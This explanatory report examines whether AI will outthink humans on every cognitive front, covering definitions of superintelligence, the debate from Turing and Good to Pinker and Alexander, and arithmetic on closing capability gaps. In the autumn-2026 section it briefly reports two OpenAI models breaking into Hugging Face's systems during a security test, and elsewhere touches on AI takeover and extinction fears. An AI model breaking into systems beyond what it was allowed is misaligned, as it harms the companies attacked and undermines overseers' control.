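# Whether AI Will Outthink Humans on All Fronts, and What the Lack of a Disproof Shows

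## The claim and the dispute about it

Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Many people in and around artificial intelligence (AI) expect machines to reach that level. Some go further and claim that AI systems will eventually surpass humans at every cognitive task. This report calls that the all-fronts claim. A "front" is one kind of mental work on which people and machines can compete, such as proving theorems or planning a budget. CBS News, in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, described superintelligence as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", a phrase from a petition by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt its development. Other definitions require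 less, and *Superintelligence is already here, today*, a March 2026 essay in the newsletter Noahpinion, used one to declare that machines already qualify.

Arguments about the claim tend to stall on two stock replies. Sceptics say you cannot prove it will happen, and believers say you cannot prove it won't. The essayist Freddie deBoer gave an early version of the sceptics' reply in *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, where he objected that no computer scientist has equations from which runaway AI follows. In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander put the believers' reply more carefully in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He grants that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a compelling argument that it will do so at any particular level, including just short of human ability.

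Both replies are true. Nobody has derived the arrival of superintelligence from premises everyone accepts, and no attempted proof of its impossibility has been generally accepted. But the replies are ambiguous, because "it" can stand for several different claims.

### Four claims that people run together

1. Superintelligence is physically possible.
2. Humans will build it some day.
3. Humans will build it soon.
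4. It will be catastrophic.

The first three are the subject here. Catastrophe comes in only where the quarrel over proof turns on it.

If humans build superintelligence soon, they build it some day, and if they ever build it, it must be possible. Neither implication holds in reverse. A consistent person therefore considers "possible" at least as likely as "some day", and "some day" at least as likely as "soon", though the gaps between them may be wide. A proof that physics forbids superintelligence would refute all three claims, while a missed deadline would refute only the claim that humans would build it by then.

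Evidence for one claim may not support another. Proof that no law of nature caps a machine's intellect at the human level would not show what such a machine would cost, whether anyone knows how to make it, or whether governments would allow it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as CBS News reported. If such a ban held and other countries matched it, superintelligence would be less likely to arrive but no less possible. Likewise, a doubt about one claim may not count against another. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told CBS News that AI will need years, if not decades, to match human skills comprehensively. That is a reason to doubt that AI will do so soon, but it is consistent with AI doing so some day.

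Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a separate question from the other three. Jerry Kaplan, who lectures at Stanford, has argued that AI may already have reached something like artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Yet he told Yascha Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, that he puts extinction by AI in the same category as aliens landing tomorrow, though he would not rule it out categorically. Prakash Narayanan, a commentator, takes a more extreme position in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, his debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira. He expects AI to start improving itself within a year and thinks it may already be smarter than any individual human, but he puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". People can also fear a disaster without believing in superintelligence, since a much weaker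 system might help someone make a biological weapon.

Sceptics who ignore these differences can end up arguing for the other side. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026) rejects the assumptions that AI is approaching human intelligence, that it may soon exceed it, and that this would threaten humanity. Its quickest rebuttal is to replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and note how much more plausible the sentence becomes, giving the example of AI designing a universal vaccine. This argument concerns consequences, but it also assumes a very capable machine, which makes the first two assumptions harder to deny.

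Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recommends examining demonstrated capability, likelihood and consequence separately, because we can infer little about an outcome's probability from its severity. It uses the Manhattan Project as its model. In 1942 physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reactions could release it. The advice is good, but it is harder to follow for AI, because nobody has a theory of how intelligent a machine can become that is comparable to the theory of nuclear reactions Bethe used.

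### From Turing's radio talk to Bostrom's book

The claim is about as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing (1951) presented it in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on *The '51 Society*, a BBC Home Service discussion programme produced in Manchester. He asked his listeners to assume, for the sake of argument, that thinking machines were a genuine possibility, and he reasoned about what would follow. Once they had started, he said, they would probably soon outstrip human powers, and people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*.

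The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, supplied the step that most later versions of the claim repeat. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intellect far behind. AI researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement.

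Good took a position on all four claims. He thought the machine was possible and, as quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, more probable than not to be built within the twentieth century. He believed that human survival depended on building it early, which is nearly the opposite of predicting catastrophe. He added a condition, quoted in Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?*, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His date was wrong, but his guess about the design has held up better. He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

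In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He called the event a singularity, a point past which old models of human affairs stop working. Telling the Future notes that this deadline has also passed. Two missed dates are a fair reason to distrust the next one, but they are very little evidence about whether superhuman intelligence is possible.

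Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide readership. He was cautious about timing. He read expert opinion as giving human-level machine intelligence a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of the century, and a real chance of arriving much earlier or much later. His definition is now widely used. Majid Rafizadeh quotes it in *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, a column suggesting that the highest intelligence might favour kindness over domination.

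### The systems that people argue about

The machines now at the centre of the argument, most of them large language models, did not exist when Bostrom wrote. A large language model is a program that predicts the next fragment of a text using billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are large language models trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

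Training automatically sets a model's parameters. In pretraining, the model repeatedly makes predictions over an enormous quantity of text, and after each one an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* describes pretraining as the core, computationally intensive phase that gives a model its base knowledge. In a later phase, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens behaviour that earns a reward.

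Engineers do not write the resulting abilities into the program. Infostart's *Az emberiség jövőjét teszik kockára az AI vezető fejlesztői* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, who leads research at OpenAI, has said that people grow these systems more than they design them and that the outcome sometimes surprises the developers. He added that the further machines pull ahead of people, the harder it becomes to judge what they can do. The dispute is hard to settle in large part because nobody can predict a model's future abilities from its design, so both camps argue from measurements and trends.

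They argue most about scaling, the practice of making models larger and training them on more data with more computing power. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Aaronson framed the 2022 debate as whether GPT-n, the nth model in OpenAI's GPT series, will do all the intellectual work that humans do, in the limit of large n. The measurements come mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that let researchers compare models with one another and with people. Well-known examples are ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Noahpinion observes that most benchmarks for AGI concentrate on things that computers could not do in 2021, so a high score shows that a model has overcome a limitation people had already noticed.

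### Coxon's resignation and the autumn of 2026

By the summer of 2026, the heads of several AI companies were suggesting that the singularity was near or had already arrived. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* collected their statements. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity at the "foothills of the singularity", and Elon Musk and then OpenAI's Sam Altman later announced that it had arrived. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia called such talk made up. The scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the word. OpenAI had also disclosed in July that two of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal security test.

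On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

Coxon claimed that AI models "will soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything" and transform any field overnight, as quoted in Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). He also claimed that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Headlines focused on the danger, but the danger depends on the predicted capability, because Coxon told CBS News in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could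 grow "smart enough* that current AI poses no imminent threat. His alarm rests on a forecast that he asserted in his posts more than he argued for it.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher still at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reproduces posts in which Hubinger rated the risk from present models as low and said that he feared superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. His figure therefore depends partly on a forecast of AI capability, and someone could accept it while disagreeing with him about how likely superintelligence is. For example, if extinction comes only through superintelligence, a 10% risk could reflect a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives within the decade and a 20% chance that it then kills everyone, or a 10% chance that it arrives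 and a certainty that it then kills everyone.

Little of this was new. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* lists earlier resignations, including that of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who left Google in 2023. It also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher already gave "doom" a probability of 5 to 10%. It guesses at why Coxon's departure got more attention, and its possible reasons include the Hugging Face attack and a mathematical result. On the day of his post, OpenAI had announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

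The magazine Prospect found the reaction dismaying because, it said, journalists had assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. The objection has some force, given Pachocki's remark about surprised developers. Coxon's defenders can answer that he left before any of his Anthropic shares vested and had nothing to gain from hype. These points affect how far to trust Coxon, but they don't show whether machines will overtake people.

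On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the pace of capability gains, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly agreed with him. Alexander and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker debated the question of capability itself most directly, in an exchange of open letters. Pinker denied that intelligence is a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals through clever humans to superintelligence. Alexander answered that each GPT generation had been better than the last and that Pinker had doubted the next step every time. Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*, a Chinese summary of his letter. He still thinks the danger of extinction is exaggerated.

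In late November Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving". He was reacting to news that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics, with Claude's help. Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'* reported the problem as solved, but Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* correctly reported that nobody had yet verified the proof. Wang still drew the sweeping conclusion that AI no longer lacks the intelligence to outperform the best humans everywhere, only the practical know-how and experimentation. But he also called it "lazy thinking" to assume that superintelligence is inevitable, and urged the industry to leave its default path.

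## What it would mean to outthink humans on all fronts

Wang set a demanding standard when he wrote that AI no longer lacks the intelligence to outperform the best humans everywhere. Many people who talk about superintelligence have an easier standard in mind, one that a machine could meet decades before it met Wang's.

### Which humans, which tasks

Good and Bostrom wrote the classic definitions of a machine that outthinks people, and the Future of Life Institute included another in its October 2025 statement on superintelligence. OpenAI's stated goal is AGI, which its charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus, quotes that phrase to attack it. Katja Grace and colleagues also needed a definition for their 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, so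 they asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Definition | Which humans | Which tasks | One system or many | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Anyone, however clever | All intellectual activities | One machine | No |
| Bostrom | Not specified | Virtually all domains of interest | One intellect | No |
| Future of Life Institute | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Not specified | No |
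| OpenAI's charter | Not specified | Most economically valuable work | Either | Not ruled out |
| Grace and colleagues | Human workers | Every task | Either | Yes |

Good's machine has to far surpass the cleverest person at everything. Since nobody is the best at everything, it has to far surpass the best mathematician at mathematics and the best novelist at writing novels. Beating the median person is far easier. Chess programs could beat most adults long before Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The Future of Life Institute's phrase "all humans" might mean each human singly or the whole species working together. Particle physics is the work of thousands of people over decades, so a machine could be better at it than any one physicist and still get less done than the whole field.

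Because Bostrom's definition includes the word "virtually", a machine that greatly exceeded people at everything except negotiation would be a superintelligence, but the all-fronts claim would still be false. The claim would be true if a machine were slightly better than people at everything, though that machine wouldn't be a superintelligence because it wouldn't greatly exceed them. People who write "virtually all" or "essentially all" don't say how many exceptions they allow.

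Other definitions are looser still. The journalist Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, requires only that systems outperform humans on "a wide variety of cognitive tasks". He adds that superintelligence has no precise definition but that we seem to be approaching it. OpenAI's "most" would let a system qualify while people remained better at nearly half of all valuable work. The company's 2023 agreement with Microsoft went further, according to documents that The Information reported, and tied AGI to the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects that a thing's economic value can change with demand even when the thing itself stays the same. Under a definition based on economic value, a system could therefore become AGI just because demand for it rose.

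The claim that AI will outthink humans on all fronts is about AI systems in the plural, so it doesn't require one system to do everything. Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, expects artificial minds to exceed ours in many dimensions but insists that "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares them to industrial machines, which after 200 years outrun and outlift any person as a class, though no single machine beats an average human at everything he or she does. Someone can accept all of that and still hold the all-fronts claim. A program that passed each request to the best available specialist system would also work as a single system, at least for jobs that divide neatly. Running a hospital doesn't divide neatly, because somebody has to notice when a budget problem is really a staffing problem, and AI would have to be better than humans at noticing this too.

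Good, Bostrom and the Future of Life Institute limit the comparison to thinking, but thinking is hard to separate from physical work. A surgeon's brain directs her hands, and Kelly argues that people think with their whole bodies, including the nervous system in the gut. A rough way to separate the two is to imagine a person and an AI system operating the same robot by remote control. If the person does the job better, the AI is behind on a mental front, even if the job is physical.

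The wording of a question can shift a forecast by decades. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task and, separately, when they would be able to take over every occupation. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should have been close.

### Better on average, better at everything

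A system is superior on average if its mean score across the fronts is higher than the human mean, and superior on every front if it scores higher on each one. A system that is superior on every front is also superior on average, but the reverse doesn't follow. The scores here are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Front | Best human | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 70 | 95 |
| Translating | 75 | 92 |
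| Writing software | 80 | 88 |
| Planning a budget | 85 | 86 |
| Keeping a difficult client | 90 | 54 |
| **Average** | **80** | **83** |

The system leads on four of the five fronts, and its average is higher. Someone could truthfully say that AI had overtaken the best humans overall, but a firm that dismissed its account managers as a result would lose its difficult clients.

The average also depends on which items it includes and how they are weighted. If keeping clients counts twice, because the firm cares about it twice as much, the human mean rises to 81.7 and the system's falls to 78.2, which reverses the ranking even though nobody's abilities have changed. Anyone who reports that AI is ahead on average has made both choices, knowingly or not.

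Whether AI outthinks humans on every front depends on how people divide up the fronts, but not on how they weight them. Translation could be one front or several thousand, one for each language, and finer divisions create more places where humans might stay ahead. If the divisions are fine enough, someone will find a trivial exception, such as a woman's ability to guess what her sister is about to say. Bostrom's phrase "of interest" rules these out but leaves open whose interest counts.

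### The slowest front sets the date

Suppose a system trails the best humans by 10 points on one front and by 30 on another. The first gap closes at 5 points a year, so it takes 2 years. The second closes at 2 points a year and takes 15, so the system needs 15 years to catch up on all fronts. In general, the time to close each gap is its size divided by the rate at which it is closing, and the total wait is the longest of these times. If any gap isn't closing, the system never catches up on all fronts.

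If the system keeps improving on its fast front after passing people there, its average overtakes the human average after about 5.7 years, more than nine years before it is ahead on every front. Doubling the speed on the fast front shortens the 5.7 years to 3.3 but doesn't change when the system gets ahead on every front.

So a run of spectacular results in mathematics is weak evidence of when AI will lead on every front, unless progress in mathematics also speeds up the slower fronts. It might, as Good expected of machines that can design machines.

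A gap can also narrow every year and never close. If the system makes up 10 points in the first year, 5 in the next, 2.5 in the one after that and so on, it will never make up more than 20 in total. A 30-point gap would shrink towards 10 but never fall below it.

Forecasters don't know the rates, and putting probabilities on them makes "all" look even harder. If AI has a 95% chance of outthinking humans on each of 20 fronts by some date, and the fronts are independent, its chance of doing so on all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If it will succeed on either all of them or none, the chance is 95%. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether mental abilities rise together, which is partly what people dispute when they argue about the nature of intelligence.

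### The objection that intelligence is not one quantity

Kelly thinks that believers in superhuman AI picture intelligence as a ladder, with small animals at the bottom, geniuses near the top and machines about to pass them. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, but nobody has evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human can do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly concludes that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

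Kelly's own argument doesn't support so strong a conclusion. He says that squirrels exceed humans at one type of cognition and that calculators exceed us at another, and both comparisons make sense. The all-fronts claim only requires a comparison of that kind on each front, without adding up the results or putting them on a common scale. Kelly also denies that any one entity will do everything better than we do, which he could hardly do if the claim were meaningless. His objection does weaken the claim that AI will be better on average, because an average requires a common unit for tasks as different as proving theorems and dealing with clients.

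Kelly has a better argument about trade-offs. He says engineers can't optimise every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist would. The no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns the performance of search methods averaged over all possible problems, formalises a related idea. But the all-fronts claim compares machines with people, so a general system can satisfy it while losing to specialised machines. If people score 50 on a front, a general system 70 and a specialised system 90, the general system still beats people on that front.

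Pinker came to a similar view from cognitive science. In a June 2022 exchange of essays with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), he called the concept of general intelligence meaningless. He thought most descriptions of AGI were either mystical or circular. His example of a circular one was "smarter than humans in every way", which leaves "smarter" undefined.

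Steven Pinker proposed that intelligence is the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy can be smart for a team that wants to win but stupid for one that wants to throw the game, or smart under professional rules but stupid under college rules. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that engineers will produce "just better and better gadgets". He asked who cares whether the best autonomous driver would also make a good baby-sitter. *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022), a New Savanna blog post about a later round of the debate, connects Pinker's insistence on mechanisms with his long work on regular and irregular verbs.

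The charge of circularity is fair, but Pinker's own definition largely answers it. For each goal in each environment, we can ask whether the person or the machine attains it better. "Smarter in every way" then means that the machine does better every time. There are far too many comparisons for anyone to make them all, but the definition isn't circular.

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence and instead gave the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics that Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If thinking is a kind of computation, a neuron-by-neuron simulation of Einstein's brain could in principle do this. Aaronson then added equally fast versions of John von Neumann, Srinivasa Ramanujan, Jane Austen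 and Pinker himself, all able to work with thousands of copies of themselves. He thought such beings would quickly become the dominant intellectual force on earth. He said they would plainly count as superintelligent, so whether anyone can build them is a question for engineers rather than philosophers.

Pinker answered that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein's remedy for war was a world government, and not everyone would call a system superintelligent for giving such advice in seconds. Speed also helps little when the number of possibilities grows exponentially. If each extra assumption doubles the number of candidate theories, a thousandfold speed-up lets a searcher go only about ten assumptions further, because 2^10 is 1,024. Particle accelerators and clinical trials would also run no faster. Aaronson complained of a "switcheroo", because he had given his AI Einstein's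 talent for shortcuts before speeding it up.

Aaronson makes the stronger case on whether superintelligence is a coherent idea, but his example of a sped-up Einstein doesn't show what it would mean to outthink humans on all fronts. A fast Einstein with Einstein's political judgment would be no better at politics than the best human politician, which may be why Aaronson brought in other geniuses. Together, these sped-up geniuses would outpace people wherever speed matters, but the quality of their work would only match that of the best humans unless centuries of extra thought improved it, as they sometimes would. Much of the extra speed would also be wasted on tasks that have to wait for an experiment or someone's reply.

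Machines had become much more capable by autumn 2026, but Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, stood by his view that most AI doom scenarios are preposterous. He argued, in a passage that Alexander quotes, that any intelligent system is a mechanism "good at solving some problems but not others". He added that observation and experiment limit what such a system can know, and he accused his opponents of imagining a scale that ends in omniscience.

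Pinker (2026) discussed intelligence again in November, at far greater length, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a commentary in Rand's voice, gave Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism but took half of it back because he had needed fifty pages. Robbins's Rand also asked Alexander, "Smarter at what?"

Two essays in Notes from the Circus raise the same question. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who conceded in 1923 that intelligence, as a measurable capacity, is what the tests test. It also cites Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who collected some 70 expert definitions, no two of which quite agreed. It mainly objects to placing AI models on a single scale, as Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* does when it likens GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high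 schooler. School grades measure an amount only if children develop along one dimension from preschool to high school, and they may instead go through a series of different changes that happen to come in that order in humans. This is a good objection to Aschenbrenner. It also applies to calculations with gaps and years, which assume that a point is worth the same all along the scale, but not to a plain statement that the machine won or lost.

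*The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* criticizes podcast guests for ranking humans against machines without saying what they are ranking. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", roughly how little experience a system needs to learn something new. Bostrom has used the word for skill at finding means to an end. The choice of definition can reverse the ranking. Pinker pointed out in 2022 that GPT-3 had trained on half a trillion words, about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language after three years. GPT-3 wrote better than any three-year-old but was a far less efficient learner. A claim that AI will outthink humans on all fronts therefore has to cover learning unfamiliar tasks as well as performing familiar ones.

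### Cruise ships, rats and benchmarks

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, argues that machines can never be larger than people because size isn't a single quantity. A snake may be dozens of feet long but only inches tall, and a bubble has a large surface but almost nothing in it. Alexander used the parody against Pinker, writing that a cruise ship is bigger than a human being without qualification, because words that are ambiguous in marginal cases can be perfectly clear in extreme ones.

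The parody refutes the idea that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. But the cruise ship is an easy case because it exceeds a person in length, height, volume and mass. A system that is excellent at proving theorems but terrible at dealing with clients is more like the snake. The parody contains no information about AI, so it isn't evidence of whether future AI will resemble the ship or the snake.

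Alexander does offer some evidence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise the pattern in a statistic called g, the general factor behind IQ scores. He cites studies that found similar factors in rats, primates and birds. For machines, he reports that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found a single factor that explains about 80% of the variance in AI systems' benchmark scores. The research organisation Epoch AI bases its Capabilities Index on a similar idea.

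Pinker accepts g in humans but compares it to horsepower, a meaningful number that doesn't explain how a car moves. The commentator Richard Hanania suggested to him that the debates over g, with their ridiculous objections, had primed people to imagine one linear scale for all species and machines. That may be right, but people can use horsepower to predict which car will win without understanding engines. If AI abilities do rise together, the fronts are far from independent, and the chance of winning on all 20 rises from 36% towards 95%.

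However, a general factor among AI systems doesn't show where the human level lies on each task. Suppose three generations of a model score 20, 40 and 60 at translation and 2, 4 and 6 at managing projects, while good professionals score 50 at both. The model's two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all of the variance. Yet the third generation already beats the translators, while at the same pace the model wouldn't beat the project managers until the twenty-sixth. The factor also reflects only tasks that someone has managed to turn into a benchmark.

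Alexander's most useful reply concerns jaggedness, the unevenness of an AI system's abilities, which he calls "spikiness". He agrees that AI is now better than people at many things and worse at others, but says that if it keeps improving, it should eventually become better than people even at the things it is relatively bad at. Similarly, a decathlete may be much weaker at the 1,500 metres than at the long jump and still outrun nearly all the spectators.

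This answers Pinker's sentence about mechanisms. Every system is good at some problems and not at others, but that counts against the all-fronts claim only if people are better at some of the problems the system handles badly. The fact that the system is a mechanism doesn't guarantee that they will be, and people are mechanisms too by Pinker's definition.

But Alexander's conclusion doesn't follow from improvement alone. AI has to keep improving on its weak fronts, and the gains can't shrink too fast, or a 30-point gap will narrow to 10 points and stay there. If he is right that GPT-6 is better than GPT-2 "in every way", AI has improved on every front so far. That supports his conclusion but doesn't show that AI will reach the human level on each front before progress there levels off. Together with the general factor, his argument makes a good case that AI could pass people on most fronts.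 For the last few, he needs evidence about those fronts in particular, which he doesn't give.

### Whether empathy, taste and moral authority count

A sceptic might concede that AI will surpass humans in mathematics and programming but deny that it will do so in empathy, taste and moral authority. A believer might answer that these aren't cognitive tasks. Bostrom would find it hard to give that answer, because his 1998 paper lists general wisdom and social skills, alongside scientific creativity, among the fields in which a superintelligence would be much smarter than the best human brains.

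Empathy includes working out what someone feels and responding in a way that helps. A hospital could compare a machine with its best nurse on both, so this part of empathy is a front. Empathy also includes feeling something oneself, which isn't a front, because being moved by another person's grief isn't a way of outthinking anybody. A machine might comfort patients better than any nurse while feeling nothing. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* points out that performance doesn't settle whether a system experiences anything.

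Tasks that depend on taste raise another problem, because for some of them a person's own verdict is the standard. A machine could beat people at predicting which new novels will still have readers in fifty years, but in choosing the wallpaper a customer likes best, it can do no better than agree with her every time. Taken literally, then, "every cognitive task" includes some on which people can't lose, so a sensible version of the all-fronts claim has to exclude those tasks or require only that machines match people on them.

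Whether morality counts as one of the fronts depends on what reason can do. *The Exceptional Place of Human Reason* (Science and Culture Today, 2026) summarises an essay by the philosopher Sasha Mudd, who contrasts David Hume's view with Immanuel Kant's. Hume held that reason only finds the means to what our passions make us want. Kant thought that reason can also judge whether an end is worth pursuing and whether pursuing it treats other people as mere tools. Pinker sides with Hume and says that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent. If that is right, choosing ultimate goals isn't a cognitive task, and AI could outthink humans on all fronts without being better at it. If Kant is right, choosing goals may be the most important front, and a machine that merely optimised would do worse than humans at it.

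Authority is separate from thinking ability. A defendant may want a jury of fellow citizens even if a machine weighs the evidence better. So it seems reasonable that Grace and colleagues told the researchers they surveyed to ignore aspects of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a juror.

Listing the tasks that the all-fronts claim covers before comparing machines with humans prevents both sides from cheating. Believers could otherwise remove every task at which machines lose, which would make the claim true by definition. Sceptics could add "as a human being" to the description of a task so that no machine could ever perform it. For most tasks, a decent test for inclusion is whether a judge could compare two pieces of work without knowing who produced them. This test would include writing a letter of condolence and ruling on a hard moral case, although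 judges may disagree about which ruling is better, but it would exclude being somebody's fellow citizen. With such a list, the claim could be false, since the machine might lose. It is also narrower than the popular claim that AI will surpass us in every respect.

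## The argument that AI will surpass human intelligence

A fair list of tasks makes it possible for AI to lose, but it gives no reason to think that AI will win. The usual reason is an argument with four premises:

1. Human intelligence arises from physical processes.
2. Machines can do what those processes do.
3. The human brain is not the best possible arrangement for thinking.
4. Technical progress will continue unless something stops it.

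If all four are true, machines will eventually surpass human intelligence unless something stops the progress first. But they could do that and still be worse than people at, say, bringing up children. The all-fronts claim needs a fifth premise, which people who make the argument often leave unstated:

5. No human ability is exempt.

In the fourth premise, "something" has to refer to outside interference, such as a war, a ban or a lack of money. The premise then means that difficulty alone won't stop engineers before machines surpass people. If "something" could also refer to the difficulty of the problem, the premise would mean only that progress will continue unless it stops.

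### The brain as an existence proof

Human brains exist, so the laws of physics allow human-level intelligence. AI Impacts (2022), a research project on the future of AI, begins its case for superhuman AI with this point but adds that no single brain performs every task at the human level. If each brain has room for only one career's worth of skill, a machine that could do any career would have to store much more than a brain does and might cost more. AI Impacts therefore treats the whole human population as the proof. Together, people can do any task as well as the most proficient person does it, for only the cost of that person's labour. This suits the all-fronts claim, which allows many AI systems to share the work.

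Something can be physically possible even though nobody can make it. AI Impacts gives the example of a waterfall whose water moves exactly as Niagara's did over the last ten minutes. This is possible, because it has just happened, but engineers may never be able to repeat it. Intelligence looks easier to reproduce, because an AI doesn't have to match any brain particle for particle. Current systems also write, recognise images and do many other things that brains do, so it would be surprising if doing them at the human level required a completely different method that people could never find.

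In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives two arguments that people will be able to build human-level AI. The first starts from the claim that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts behave and interact according to laws. People will become able to simulate those parts closely enough to approximate a person's behaviour, and a machine that behaves like that is a human-level AI. The second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

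One weakness of the evolutionary argument is that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck to produce intelligence. Anyone who asks how likely this was must live on a planet where it happened, however rarely it happens elsewhere, so our own existence is little evidence about the odds. Copying a brain avoids this problem because evolution has already produced the brain to be copied.

Someone could also deny that the brain is a machine. Dualists in the tradition of René Descartes hold that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain, and perhaps nobody could build or simulate such a mind. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence that a nonphysical mind affects behaviour in ways no machine could reproduce. He doesn't consider the matter entirely settled. The physicist Roger Penrose accepts that the brain is mechanical but thinks it relies on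 quantum processes that no computation can capture. Chalmers answers that engineers could then build machines that use the same processes, since the argument doesn't require an AI to be a conventional computer.

The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block raised a different doubt, that a perfect emulation of a brain might still have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. By this measure, a machine that wrote better physics papers than any physicist would have surpassed physicists at physics, whether or not it understood them.

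François Chollet raised a harder objection in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that a brain is only one part of a system that also includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. The blogger Crivello quotes his summary in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet asked whether a newborn human brain would survive more than a few days in an octopus's body. He also pointed to feral children, who grow up without human culture and never acquire language.

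Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied to Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He wrote that the part of the brain that controls movement may be too specialised for eight arms, but that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, just as they learn to fly aeroplanes. He also argued that evolution had no reason to produce a brain that could manage without other humans, because human infants have always grown up among them, so the case of feral children doesn't show that engineers couldn't produce one.

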